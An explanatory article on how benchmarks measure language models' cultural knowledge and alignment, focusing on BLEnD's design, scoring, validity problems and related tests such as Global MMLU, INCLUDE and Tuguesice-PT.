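# Benchmarks for multilingual cultural knowledge and cultural alignment of language models

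## What is a cultural benchmark, and what does it try to measure?

A cultural benchmark tests how well a language model handles the customs, norms and values of particular groups. Chatbots now serve users in most countries, and a model can write fluently in a user's language yet suggest a meal plan with an ingredient that the user's religion forbids. Dev, Prabhakaran and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework to Quantify Cultural Intelligence of AI*, warn that such fluency gives users a false sense of the model's competence. Researchers build cultural benchmarks to find these failures and to check whether a change to a model reduces them.

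A language model is a computer program that has learned to predict the next word in a text. Developers first train it on huge collections of web text, then fine-tune it, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data, such as sample requests with good replies. In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) ran an automatic tagger over samples of both kinds of data and found cultural content in about 65% of the documents from one web collection, compared with 12% of the requests in one fine-tuning set. A developer who wants a model to do better on Korean customs, for example, may therefore fine-tune it again on Korean material and compare its benchmark scores before and after.

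A benchmark is a fixed set of test items and a rule for scoring a model's answers. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, also includes in its definition the phenomenon that the items and the rule are supposed to represent. In the arithmetic benchmark GSM8K, the items are school math word problems, the rule gives credit only for exactly the right answer, and the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning. Culture is harder to define, so Dev and colleagues use a working definition from anthropology, in which culture is what people make, do and think.

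### One wedding gift, four kinds of test

A guest at a Japanese wedding usually gives money. The guest puts the notes in a decorated envelope, the *shūgi-bukuro*, writes their name on it, and hands it to a receptionist at the party. In the United States, a guest is more likely to buy something from the couple's list of household goods. A test-maker could turn this difference into at least four quite different items.

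The simplest item is a question of fact, such as what guests usually give at a wedding in Japan (cash in an envelope). Answering it takes cultural knowledge, meaning knowledge of a group's facts and habits. Another item might describe a guest who arrives at a reception in Osaka with a boxed toaster, then ask whether this was acceptable. A model could answer the first question correctly and still get this one wrong, for instance by calling the toaster an insult when the hosts would merely find it odd. A third item could concern the values behind the custom, such as whether a gift to a relative is a duty or a free choice. That question has no correct answer, so researchers can only compare the model's answer with survey answers from people in each country. Finally, a user might ask for a few lines to go with the envelope for a manager's daughter, and readers who know the setting would have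 to judge whether the tone is right.

People can also have some of these abilities without the others. A visitor with a good guidebook would pass the factual item but might fail the rest. A Japanese guest who finds the custom a tiresome expense would know the rule and judge the toaster correctly, but might disagree with the majority on the survey question.

Cultural alignment broadly means how closely a model's judgements, stated values or behaviour match those of a given population, but studies define it differently. Branco, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés*, discuss a 2024 definition under which researchers give the model a sociological survey and compare its answers with those of real respondents. They reject this definition. They want to know whether a model can handle the things a group regards as its own culture, and they doubt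 that survey answers sorted by class or education capture that. They point out that people in Portugal love fado music whatever their schooling. The disagreement is mostly about which quality to call cultural alignment, so better survey technique would not settle it.

### The four-part classification

In *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) sorted 20 benchmarks by the idea of culture behind each. They picked the benchmarks by hand and do not claim that the sample represents the field.

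Their first class is culture as knowledge: facts, traditions and symbols that a person can recall. The factual question about Japanese weddings belongs here, as does BLEnD, a set of questions about everyday life in 16 countries and regions. Another class, culture as preference, treats a culture as a set of shared moral, social or political attitudes. Researchers usually take these from surveys or from the pooled judgements of annotators, the people who label the data. AlKhamissi and colleagues include NormAd in this class. In that benchmark, models judge the etiquette of characters in stories set in 75 countries. The class therefore includes both the toaster story and the survey question, although a model could do well on one and badly on the other.

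Culture as dynamics ("performance" in the paper's abstract) is about what people do with language in a situation, where the meaning depends on the speaker, the listener and the occasion. The note to the manager's daughter comes closest to this. One of the paper's examples is CuLEmo, which tests how models understand emotion across cultures. The last class, culture as bias, concerns stereotypes in a model's output. The standard example is BBQ, a set of questions designed to elicit stereotyped answers. In a bias item about the wedding, one envelope might turn out to be empty, and the model might be asked which of two named guests, of different ethnic backgrounds, brought it. Nothing in the story identifies the guest, so a model that names one of them has guessed, and a pattern in such guesses across many items is evidence of bias.

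Many benchmarks span several classes. AlKhamissi and colleagues list BLEnD under both knowledge and dynamics. Sahu and colleagues, who adopt the same scheme, give NormAd as an example of dynamics and use a dataset called CIVICS for preference. They also had three people per language tag text samples with the classes, and measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Alpha ranged from 0.24 for French to 0.57 for Korean. When the same people tagged which place a text was about, alpha was at least 0.71 in six of the seven language samples. The samples came from training data and conversations as well as benchmarks, so these figures apply only loosely to benchmarks. Still, the classification seems more useful for asking what a benchmark's makers intended to measure than as a reliable label.

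AlKhamissi and colleagues also criticize most prominent benchmarks for treating culture as facts or survey attitudes, whereas anthropologists study it as something that people act out, argue over and change. They acknowledge that surveys let researchers compare many populations and models cheaply.

### Countries and languages as stand-ins for cultures

A benchmark can't test a model on "a culture" directly, so it needs a cultural proxy, something that represents the culture in the data. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024), a survey of the field, distinguishes demographic proxies, such as region, religion or gender, from semantic proxies, which are topics such as food or values. In practice, the proxy is usually a country or a language.

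Countries are a convenient unit for cultural benchmarks because survey organisations sample by country and researchers can recruit annotators by nationality. It is also easy to ask the same questions about several countries, or in several languages, so that scores are directly comparable. But a question written as a template, with only the country changed, may not suit every country. Branco and colleagues found an item in BLEnD about the main Thanksgiving dish in China, where people do not celebrate Thanksgiving. A benchmark about a single country, such as CLIcK for Korea or IndoCulture for Indonesia, avoids this problem because its makers can start from local life, but it still has to account for differences within the country.

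Those differences can be large. In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) asked five people from each of five regions of India the same 611 questions about daily life. They recorded an answer for a region only when at least four of its five participants agreed. The recorded answer for the most common gift to new parents was jewellery in the north, bangles in the south, clothes in the east and west, and jewellery and sweets in central India. Every region had an agreed answer to 132 of the questions, but the answer was the same in all five regions for only 52 of those (39.4%).

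Twenty-five people are a small sample of India, and the scoring was strict, counting "silk" and "silk and cotton" as a disagreement about fabrics for festive clothes. A looser rule would raise the agreement figure, but it would not remove differences like the one over harvest-festival games, where respondents from the south named jallikattu, a contest with bulls, and those from central India named kite flying. Regions agreed most on traffic questions and least on questions about festivals and rituals. This seems a fair guide to when a national label is adequate, since traffic rules are largely national, unlike festivals. AlKhamissi and colleagues likewise accept the nation as one useful layer, provided that researchers consider it alongside local, diasporic and transnational ones.

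Country labels hide more than regional differences. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* traces the choice of demographic proxies to Western debates about diversity and inclusion, and gives caste as a grouping that this choice tends to miss. For Branco and colleagues, the group that has a culture may be a nation, a town or a set of fans. Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Culture is Not Trivia*, also object that static benchmarks become outdated as cultures change. For example, if Japanese wedding guests began sending gift money by phone, an old answer key would still mark giving it in an envelope as correct. They suggest that much of this research would do better to describe its goal as localisation (fitting a product to the people who use it in a place), a more modest aim than cultural competence.

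Language is also a poor proxy for culture because many societies can share one language. A question in Spanish about what to bring to a wedding could come from Madrid, Lima or Los Angeles. AlKhamissi and colleagues criticise a benchmark called LLM-GLOBE for treating Arabic as "Middle Eastern culture", which leaves out Arabic speakers who live elsewhere. A single country can also have many languages, as India does with its 22 official ones. Language still carries some information, and Dev and colleagues list it among the cues a model could use to infer a user's setting, along with the name of a local dish or a dialect word such as "flat" for an apartment.

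### The vocabulary of measurement

Cultural knowledge and cultural alignment are what social scientists call constructs, qualities that researchers cannot observe directly and must infer from things they can. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives the example of socioeconomic status, which one might estimate from income, wealth, education and occupation. A score can misrepresent its construct, as when a rich artist with a small income looks poor because status is measured by income alone. This is easy to overlook with cultural benchmarks because so many of them report a single number. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (2026), an audit of NormAd, points out that CulturalBench, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and GlobalOpinionQA, a comparison with opinion surveys, produce scores that look alike but refer to different constructs.

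A benchmark is reliable if a model gets about the same score when it is tested again or when the questions are slightly reworded. Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the benchmark papers they reviewed used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing results, so readers often cannot tell whether a small gap between two models reflects a real difference.

Jacobs and Wallach describe repeated measurement of a person's height with a short equation:

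$$\hat{h}_n = h + \epsilon_n$$

Here $\hat{h}_n$ is the $n$-th reading, $h$ the true height and $\epsilon_n$ the error in that reading. If the errors scatter evenly around zero, the average of many readings approaches $h$. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2026) applies the same reasoning to benchmarks. Several flawed tests of mathematical skill should together give a better estimate than any one of them. This works only if the errors are unrelated to one another. People overstate their height on dating websites, men more than women, so averaging ten thousand of these heights leaves the exaggeration in place. A cultural benchmark with answers only from city-dwellers has the same problem. Adding more questions from the same people makes the score more stable but doesn't correct the bias.

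Construct validity is the degree to which a score measures the quality it is named for. The textbook chapter *Reliability and Validity of Measurement* gives the example of a researcher who measures self-esteem by the length of people's index fingers. This method is highly reliable, because it gives the same reading every day, but it has no validity. The chapter also describes a dieter whose clothes have grown loose, and who concludes that the bathroom scale is broken when it shows a gain of ten pounds. People check validity in much the same way, by comparing a measurement with whatever else they know. Bean and colleagues found that 53.4% of the papers they reviewed offered some evidence for the construct validity of their benchmark.

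This work repeatedly uses two checks, convergent and discriminant validity. Convergent validity means that different tests of the same quality agree. For example, two bathroom scales should put the members of a family in the same order. Discriminant validity means that a test agrees less with tests of other qualities. A scale's readings will be somewhat related to height, because taller people tend to be heavier, but they should match a second scale's readings much more closely. In Kearns's version for language models, a model that is above average on one mathematics benchmark should be above average on another. If its mathematics scores matched its geography trivia scores just as well, there would be no reason to distinguish mathematical ability from a general ability to do well on benchmarks.

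Scores on cultural tests can also reflect general knowledge, because a model that knows more about everything will also know more about wedding customs. *Conceptual Cultural Index* (2026) argues that overall accuracy on most existing cultural benchmarks mixes culture-specific difficulty with ordinary gaps in general knowledge. Agreement between tests can also mislead. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Several such systems treat arrests as if they were crimes, so their scores would probably agree, and that agreement would hide their shared error. Two cultural benchmarks could agree for the same reason if both equate a culture with a country and take their answers from people who are easy to reach online.

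## How is a test of everyday cultural knowledge built and scored?

*BLEnD* (Myung, Lee and colleagues, 2024) tests knowledge of everyday life that local people take for granted and seldom write down. Its questions cover 16 countries and regions in 13 languages, with topics such as birthday food and school sports. The researchers chose such topics because many earlier benchmarks drew on sources like Wikipedia, which contain little about daily life in much of the world. Others have since extended, translated and criticised BLEnD, so its methods and weaknesses are unusually well documented.

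### Writing the questions

At least two native speakers from each place wrote 10 to 15 questions on each of six topics: food, sport, family, education, holidays and leisure, and working life. They had to avoid yes-or-no questions and stereotyped subjects, such as who looks after the children at home, and were discouraged from writing purely factual questions. Myung and colleagues then removed duplicates and any question that could apply to only one country, for example because it contained a local proper name.

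This left 500 templates, such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?" For each place, the researchers replaced "your country" with the place's name, and native speakers translated the questions into the local language. The United States and the United Kingdom have the 500 questions in English only. The other 14 places have them in both English and a local language, for a total of 15,000 questions.

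These are parallel items, the same questions asked about several places, and they are the main reason for the design. Myung and colleagues knew of no earlier work that compared models across so many languages and cultures on one set of questions.

### Collecting the answers

Respondents had to be native speakers from the place they answered about and to have spent more than half their lives there. For eight countries, the researchers recruited 40 to 119 people per country through Prolific, a website for finding study participants. For the other eight places, including South Korea, Ethiopia and Northern Nigeria, they recruited only five people per place, who each answered every question. All five Ethiopians were men, and four of them had master's degrees. All five Azerbaijanis were under 30. Three of the five North Koreans had spent less than half their lives in North Korea, because the researchers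 could find so few people to ask.

Five people answered each question in their own language, without using a search engine or a chatbot. Each gave one to three short answers, or chose an option such as "not applicable to our culture". One or two reviewers per country removed answers from people who had misread the question, merged equivalent ones such as "go to bed" and "sleep", translated them into English and counted how many people gave each one. The most common answers to a question about popular street food were as follows.

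| Place | Answers, with votes |
|---|---|
| Azerbaijan | döner kebab 5 |
| United States | hot dogs 4, hamburger 1, tacos 1 |
| Mexico | tacos 5, quesadillas 3, tamales 2 |
| South Korea | stir-fried rice cakes 4, *bungeoppang* (a fish-shaped pastry) 1, *delimanjoo* (a small custard cake) 1 |
| Algeria | couscous 4, *chakhchoukha* 2, *rishta* 1 |

The most common answer to a BLEnD question received an average of 3.16 votes out of five. The average was highest in South Korea (3.50) and lowest in Northern Nigeria (2.78). On a typical question, about two of the five local people did not give the most common answer. A correct answer in BLEnD is one that local people gave, and the instructions told them that no answer was right or wrong.

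Five people are also too few to produce a complete list. If a share $p$ of the population would mention a certain answer, the chance that none of five randomly chosen people mentions it is

$$(1-p)^5$$

A model that gives an answer shared by a fifth of the population would be marked wrong about a third of the time, even though millions of people might agree with it. The leading answer can also depend on very few responses. When asked for South Korea's most popular indoor sport, two people named climbing, one badminton and one basketball, so one different response could have produced a tie.

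### Scoring a short answer

The researchers give a model each question in two prompts. In one they just ask for an answer, and in the other they tell the model to act as a person from that place who is explaining the culture to a foreigner. The final score is the average over the two prompts.

Before comparing answers, a program reduces words to a basic form, so that "hamburgers" matches "hamburger", and removes accents in languages such as Spanish and Greek. It then checks whether the model's reply $y$ contains any answer $a$ from the accepted set $A_q$ for question $q$:

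$$s_q(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } y \text{ contains some } a \in A_q \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

A model's score for a country is the percentage of questions on which $s_q$ equals 1. The researchers leave out questions that three or more annotators could not answer.

The votes don't affect this calculation. On the American street-food question, "tacos" (one vote) counts as much as "hot dogs" (four votes). And because the program only checks whether the reply contains an accepted answer, a model that names ten dishes, despite the instruction to give one, has ten chances to be marked correct.

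The lists of accepted answers also differ in length, averaging 4.38 answers per question for the United States and 2.55 for Ethiopia. This makes the American questions slightly easier, but it cannot explain much of the difference in scores. South Korea's lists are nearly as short as Ethiopia's, at 2.83 answers, yet OpenAI's GPT-4, which did best in the 2024 tests, scored 81% on the South Korean questions.

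### The multiple-choice version

Myung and colleagues added a multiple-choice format because models often replied in long sentences that were hard to compare with answers of one or two words. This format exists only in English because the wrong options come from other countries' answers, and translating all of them into every language would have taken much more work.

For the street-food question about Azerbaijan, the correct option is döner kebab, the answer with the most votes. Candidates for the wrong options are answers that received at least two votes in other countries, with at most one answer from each country. GPT-4 compares each candidate with all the Azerbaijani answers and removes any that means the same as one of them or is a type of one. "Kebabs", which two British people gave, should be removed at this stage. The finished question might offer couscous, döner kebab, hot dogs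 and tacos, in alphabetical order.

Suppose a model's first answer is *qutab*, a thin stuffed flatbread that street vendors in Azerbaijan also sell. It fails the short-answer question, because all five people said döner and nobody gave a second answer. It can still pass the multiple-choice question, where *qutab* isn't an option, by ruling out couscous as North African, hot dogs as American and tacos as Mexican.

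A model can also pass the short-answer question but fail the multiple-choice version. If it replies "tacos, hot dogs or döner" to the short-answer question, it passes because the reply contains an accepted answer, but it might choose tacos when it has to pick one option.

The multiple-choice version also weights topics differently from the short-answer version. The researchers dropped a question entirely if people in any country had marked it as not applicable, or if some country had no answer with more than one vote. They then made several items from each remaining question by combining the wrong options in different ways. As a result, 2,135 of the 3,699 items about Iran (58%) concern holidays, compared with 18% of the short-answer questions. Only 20 of the 2,345 items about West Java concern family life. A country's multiple-choice score can depend heavily on a few questions that appear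 many times.

### What models scored in 2024

The original tests included models from American, Chinese, Korean and other developers. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested. The short-answer scores below are for questions in the local language.

| Place | All models, short answer | GPT-4, short answer | GPT-4, multiple choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 79.22% | 83.19% | 93.34% |
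| Spain | 69.08% | 79.00% | 92.04% |
| Iran | 50.78% | 73.03% | 86.49% |
| North Korea | 41.92% | 49.32% | 78.59% |
| Northern Nigeria | 21.18% | 45.93% | 76.40% |
| Ethiopia | 12.18% | 25.85% | 66.52% |

The models' weak Amharic explains part of the Ethiopian result, since GPT-4 reached 46% on the same questions in English. But language does not explain every difference between countries. GPT-4 scored 32 percentage points lower on North Korea than on South Korea, although both sets of questions were in Korean.

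The gaps between countries are smaller in the multiple-choice format, where guessing alone would earn about 25%, but the two formats rank the countries similarly. When Myung and colleagues averaged the models' scores for each country, the correlation between English short answers and multiple choice was 0.98. This is limited evidence of convergent validity, because a correlation between country averages does not show that a model passes the same items in both formats. Both formats also rely on the same few people's answers, so they share any bias in those answers.

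The researchers also had people sort a sample of GPT-4's wrong answers by type. Nearly half of those about Ethiopia were stereotypical. For West Java, the model frequently answered food questions with *seblak*, a famous local dish, whatever the question was. Many of its answers about North Korea reflected a South Korean point of view, and some used words that only South Koreans use. It also made up an Azerbaijani basketball star. These errors are more informative than the percentages because they suggest that the model often had only general information about the region and guessed the specifics.

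### The 2026 competition

*SemEval-2026 Task 7* (Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues, 2026) extended BLEnD to 33 language-culture pairs, with additions including Basque, Irish, Tagalog and Moroccan Arabic. SemEval is a workshop series in which research teams compete on shared language tasks. At least five local people answered the questions for each new pair. Local annotators also checked the multiple-choice items and flagged any with more than one right option.

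The organisers barred participants from training or fine-tuning models on the data, or using it as examples in a prompt. They wanted to see how systems performed on cultures they had not been specially prepared for. More than 140 participants registered, and 62 teams made final submissions.

On the new short-answer questions, the top-ranked team, king001, averaged 59.5%, the same as the organisers' baseline, which was GPT-4.1 (an OpenAI model from 2025) with a simple prompt. The team's system looked up passages about the region in a database and gave them to a newer model, GPT-5.2. The system beat the baseline by 17 points on Ecuador in Spanish and by 10 points on the Basque Country in Basque, but lost by 14 points on Singapore in Tamil. Smaller differences for a single place mean little, because a score near 60% on 500 questions has a standard error of about two points.

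The multiple-choice scores were much higher. The winning team, GUIR, averaged 94.81% with a system in which several copies of a model debated the doubtful answers, and plain GPT-4.1 averaged 92.69%. Both scored above 99% on Bulgaria. Scores this high leave too little room to separate strong models clearly, but the format can still expose some of their weaknesses. One team found that models were sensitive to the order of the options, which should not matter to someone who knows the answer.

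The main rankings use only the new questions because the old ones may have leaked. On the original questions, king001 scored 100% for China and 97.8% for Ethiopia in Amharic. GPT-4.1 scored 35.4% on the same Amharic questions. Ousidhoum and colleagues think it plausible that GPT-5 and Google's Gemini models had been fine-tuned on BLEnD, which has been public since 2024. The scores alone cannot confirm this, since a system that found the published answers through search would produce the same pattern. Either way, a near-perfect score on the original questions is now poor evidence of cultural knowledge. The ban on training applied to the competing teams, who had no control over what their models' developers had done earlier.

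### Should a near match count?

The short-answer scorer can reject answers that any local reader would accept. In Persian, the formal word for bread is *nān* and the everyday word is *nūn*, so a program that compares spellings treats them as different answers. People also write numbers as words or in different sets of digits.

To measure the effect, Iranmanesh, Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *TARAZ*, rescored models' answers to BLEnD's Persian questions. They first standardised spellings and digits. Then they used a Persian language model to turn each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and accepted any answer close enough to a human one. GPT-5's score rose from 73.2% to 85.8%, and the score of Claude Opus 4.1, an Anthropic model, rose from 79.4% to 85.8%, so changing only the scoring rule removed Claude's six-point lead.

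The SemEval competition's organisers deliberately kept exact matching. Their example is a person who has a croissant for breakfast. "Cake" and "bread" are close in meaning to "croissant", but they describe different breakfasts, and a cultural test should distinguish between them. A general similarity score cannot show which differences matter to local people.

Both sides are partly right, and the size of the error is uncertain. When Iranmanesh and colleagues had GPT-5 judge the same answers against the human ones, it scored its own at 71.9% and Claude's at 81.6%, close to the exact-match results. But their similarity measure agreed with human judges better than language models did. A separate check of Persian answers in the competition points the same way, with human annotators rating GUIR's system 18 points above its automatic score.

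For Persian at least, exact matching seems to mark many good answers wrong. This matters most for comparisons between countries, because the tools for reducing words to a basic form vary by language. Myung and colleagues had a full tool for English, but for Assamese they used one that only splits text into words. A model could therefore lose more points for harmless variations in Assamese than in English. Longer lists of accepted spellings and synonyms, which annotators supplied for the competition, would reduce the problem without accepting "bread" when the correct answer is "croissant".

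### Objections to asking every country the same questions

Branco and colleagues object first to the kind of question used in BLEnD, such as what young people in Spain usually drink at a nightclub. Any answer is a loose generalisation with many exceptions, and people will reasonably choose different answers. They argue that such questions end up testing stereotypes or the picturesque customs that tourists notice. They would rather ask for a single fact that anyone who grew up in the country should know, such as who its first king was.

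To avoid stereotypes, BLEnD also told question writers to stay away from stereotyped subjects and took the answers from local people. It discouraged factual questions in order to test ordinary habits that reference works leave out. Its error analysis gives this approach some support, since many of GPT-4's clichés about Ethiopia and West Java did not match what local people had said. The approach works less well in the multiple-choice format, because when every wrong option comes from another country, the most stereotyped association with the right country will often be enough to answer correctly.

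Another objection is that questions don't always transfer well from one country to another. BLEnD's filter was supposed to remove questions that made sense in only one country, but it missed the Thanksgiving question about China. The sample items that Myung and colleagues published have less obvious problems. The Arabic version of the street-food question uses the phrase *al-aklāt al-shaʿbiyya*, which usually means popular or traditional dishes. That probably explains why Algerians answered with couscous and other dishes that families cook at home. Similarly, an English question about a popular weekend activity for families with a child became a question about housework (*aikin gida*) in Hausa, and the most common answer from Northern Nigeria was sweeping.

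These answers are also the answer key for the English versions of the questions. A model that names a real Algerian street food in reply to the English question could therefore be marked wrong because the Algerian respondents answered a different question. A few examples don't establish how common this problem is, but they show that flaws in the test, as well as in the model, can lower a score.

Translators sometimes adapted a question to solve the problem. The item on the most important benefit for employees makes little sense in North Korea, so the Korean version asks which of three state rewards workers value most. The new question suits the country better, but unlike the other versions, it lists the possible answers.

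The designers accept such risks mainly so that scores can be compared directly across countries. If Koreans and Ethiopians answered different questions, nobody could tell whether a lower score meant that a model knew less about Ethiopia or that the Ethiopian questions were harder. BLEnD also has some protection against questions that don't suit a country. People could mark a question as not applicable, and one such answer from any country removed it from the multiple-choice version. The short-answer version has less protection. In the 2026 competition, the organisers kept inapplicable questions in the data, and every short-answer score for a single place is a multiple of 0.2, which is what 500 equally weighted questions would produce. Questions with no sensible local answer may therefore have lowered some scores.

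Branco and colleagues point out that chatbot users do not usually begin their questions with "in Spain" or "in Portugal", so a benchmark that names the country gives the model a clue that real users leave out. To test how much this matters, they wrote Tuguesice-PT, a set of 327 questions about Portugal that never mention the country. They also made a Portuguese version of BLEnD with 232 questions. Each model answered both sets twice, once with the question alone and once with an instruction to assume a Portuguese cultural context.

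The instruction raised the score of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, from 35.8% to 77.7% on Tuguesice-PT. On the Portuguese BLEnD, where the questions already contained the clue, its score hardly changed (55.2% and 54.7%). Gemini could evidently answer many questions about Portugal but often did not treat a question in Portuguese as being about Portugal, a failure that BLEnD could not have revealed.

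The country name in a BLEnD question is a clue that would be hard to remove. Spain and Mexico share a language, and the English version covers all 16 places, so a question about "the most popular indoor sport" would have no single right answer unless it named a country. BLEnD is meant to test whether a model has information about a place, and naming the place is reasonable for that purpose.

Tuguesice-PT also seems to measure how readily a model treats a question as being about Portugal. Gervásio 70B, a version of Meta's Llama 70B fine-tuned for Portuguese, beat the original Llama by 14 points when the questions were asked without further instructions. Branco and colleagues take this as a sign that their questions are better at identifying a model specialised in a culture. But when the models were told to assume Portuguese culture, Llama scored slightly higher, at 63.3% to Gervásio's 60.9%.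 The fine-tuning seems to have made the model more likely to treat questions as being about Portugal, without giving it more knowledge of the country. That would help a user in Lisbon, but a short instruction gave Llama the same benefit without further training.

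## How do other knowledge tests differ in their questions and answer formats?

The contrast between BLEnD and Tuguesice-PT suggests that a score depends heavily on who wrote the questions and what they considered worth asking. Other knowledge tests take their questions from exams, local researchers, paid annotators or web searches. The answer format matters just as much, since the same model can score 90% in one format and 60% in another when tested on the same facts.

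### Exam questions, translated and local

The cheapest way to test a model in many languages is to translate an English exam. Developers usually choose MMLU, a set of about 14,000 four-option questions on 57 subjects from algebra to law. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2025) provides a version in 42 languages. Professionals translated or corrected the questions for 14 languages, community contributors did so for 11, and 16 have only machine translations.

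Singh and colleagues also had 200 annotators read 2,850 of the English questions and mark those that required knowledge of a culture, a place or a dialect. These "culturally sensitive" questions made up 28% of the sample. One requires picking out the false statement about voting behaviour in the United States, and another involves a "Mom & Pop" business, an American phrase for a small family firm. Of the sensitive questions, 64.5% needed knowledge of North America and 20.4% of Europe. Good answers to them in Yoruba therefore mostly show an ability to read Yoruba and knowledge of the United States. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that they kept the original questions and added none about other cultures.

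They then ranked 14 models on the whole annotated sample and on each part of it. The rankings shifted by an average of 3.7 positions on the culturally agnostic questions and 7.3 on the sensitive ones. The 7.3 must be a total for the whole list, or about half a place per model, because even reversing the list would move each model by only seven places on average.

The two parts also differ in ways that have little to do with culture. The agnostic questions are 72% of the sample, so a ranking based on them is bound to resemble the overall ranking. Science and mathematics make up a third of the sample but only 2.9% of the sensitive questions. A model that is weak at algebra would therefore rank higher on the sensitive questions, regardless of what it knew about culture.

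*INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) avoids translation by using exams that local bodies wrote in their own languages. The 1,926 exams come from 52 countries and include school papers, medical and legal licensing exams, and driving tests. The right answer to a driving-test question about the speed limit in towns, for example, can differ by country.

Many questions in local exams, however, don't test local knowledge. Romanou and colleagues classed 34.4% of the questions as independent of region, such as those on mathematics and physics, and only 16.4% as cultural, meaning they concern a region's history, language or social norms. They labelled whole exams rather than single questions, so every question in a national history exam counts as cultural. Exams also vary in difficulty, so a lower score in Greek than in Persian does not show that a model knows less about Greece.

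History allows a fairer comparison, because some places set exams on both their own history and world history. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which did best in the 2024 tests with about 77% overall, scored higher on world history than on local history in every language except Telugu. This is reasonable evidence of a gap in local knowledge, although the national history exams may go into more detail.

### Questions by local writers

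Exams cover what schools and licensing bodies want people to know. *Global PIQA* (2025) instead tests everyday common sense, using questions that more than 350 researchers from over 65 countries wrote in their own languages. It is based on PIQA, an English test in which each item gives a goal and two proposed ways of reaching it, only one of which works. An Amharic item in this style might offer two ways of keeping *injera*, a soft flatbread, fresh overnight.

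These items form the non-parallel split, with 100 in each of 136 language varieties. About 60% refer to local food, customs or other culturally specific things. Most groups wrote everything by hand. One spent a month adapting sentences from family and friends, and another read its items aloud to parents and grandparents. Two groups that started from a language model's drafts kept 14.6% and 22.0% of them.

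Scores on separately written items are hard to compare across languages, so *Global PIQA* also has a parallel split of 103 questions, written in English and translated into 131 varieties. The writers tried to keep culture out of these questions, but this was difficult. A question about melting and dissolving sugar was dropped because at least 25 of the varieties use the same verb for both. Ekpeye, a Nigerian language, has no words for north, south, east and west. The parallel questions are still a useful control, because a model that does well on them in some language but badly on the non-parallel items probably understands the language but lacks local knowledge.

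For *CulturalBench*, Chiu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) asked people to start with customs they had seen themselves, such as Singaporeans' habit of reserving seats with packets of tissues. An AI assistant turned each observation into a four-option question, which the contributor could revise to make it harder for another model. Five people from the region then answered each question, and Chiu and colleagues kept it only if at least four chose the same answer. The final set has 1,696 questions about 45 countries and regions, all in English. A model's weak Bengali therefore can't lower its score on Bangladesh, but the test also doesn't measure how the model would answer a user who writes in Bengali.

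For Tuguesice-PT, Branco and colleagues gave nine Portuguese undergraduates much stricter instructions for writing questions. The answer should be common knowledge in Portugal but differ from the one people in other Portuguese-speaking countries would give, and the question should contain no proper names. "In what year did the republican revolution take place?" meets these conditions, since the answer is 1910 in Portugal but 1889 in Brazil. Ideally, ChatGPT and similar models should also get the question wrong.

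### Questions from documents and web searches

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) wanted each question in *MSQA* to have a single short answer that would never change. Native speakers of 11 languages looked for suitable facts in encyclopedias, legal databases, dictionaries and local forums, then wrote a question about each one and cited a source. An easy Korean item might ask for the name of the first-birthday custom in which a child picks an object that foretells its future (*doljabi*). This approach avoids BLEnD's difficulty with answers that only some local people would give. It also excludes most of what BLEnD covers, because questions such as what preschool children eat as a snack have no single, permanent answer.

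*CultureScope* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) automated most of the work of producing questions. Experts drew up 140 topics, from parking regulations to attitudes towards ageing. A program combined each topic with the name of a culture, ran a Google search and had GPT-4o extract facts from the results. A language model then wrote questions about those facts. One question is about the main feature of Las Fallas, a festival in Valencia, and the options are ice sculptures, fireworks and bonfires, water fountains, and sandcastles.

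Experts who inspected a sample of the questions approved at least 99% of them. They checked that the question, the answer and the underlying fact were consistent. A model may still be able to guess the answer to a question that passes this check, because some wrong options, such as ice sculptures in Valencia, are not very plausible.

In *The GaoYao Benchmark*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compiled a much more varied collection of 182,300 items. Most come from existing tests of translation, reading, mathematics and other skills, including INCLUDE and CultureScope. The main new cultural component, SuperBLEnD, extends BLEnD from 16 to 34 cultures. Local experts answered BLEnD's questions for the 18 new cultures, and reviewers discarded about 41% of the raw data. Some questions have more than one accepted answer, such as beer and carbonated drinks for what people drink in Malaysian nightclubs.

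In such a mixed collection, a score's label can be broader than its data. GaoYao's "monocultural" score is meant to measure understanding of concepts unique to a culture, but it comes from CultureScope and so covers only Chinese and Spanish culture. Qwen3-235B, a Chinese model, ranks first on this score and ninth on general multilingual tasks. Liu and colleagues see such differences as evidence that cultural ability is distinct from general ability, but a model that knew a lot about China would produce the same pattern.

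### How the format sets the difficulty

These benchmarks also differ in how much credit a model can earn by blind guessing.

| Benchmark | Source of questions | Size | Languages | Format | Score from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global-MMLU | Translated English exams | About 14,000 per language | 42 | Four options | 25% |
| INCLUDE | Local exams | 197,243 | 44 | Four options in the standard subsets | 25% |
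| Global PIQA, non-parallel | Local researchers | 100 per variety | 136 varieties | Two options | 50% |
| Global PIQA, parallel | Translated from English | 103 per variety | 131 varieties | Four options | 25% |
| CulturalBench-Easy | Customs that people described | 1,696 | English | Four options | 25% |
| CulturalBench-Hard | The same customs | 1,696 | English | Four true-or-false judgements | 6.25% |
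| Tuguesice-PT | Portuguese students | 327 | Portuguese | Short answer | Near 0% |
| MSQA | Local documents | 1,064 | 11 | Short answer | Near 0% |
| CultureScope | Web searches | 44,100 | Chinese, Spanish and English | Mixed | Varies |
| GaoYao | Mostly existing tests | 182,300 | 26 | Mixed | Varies |

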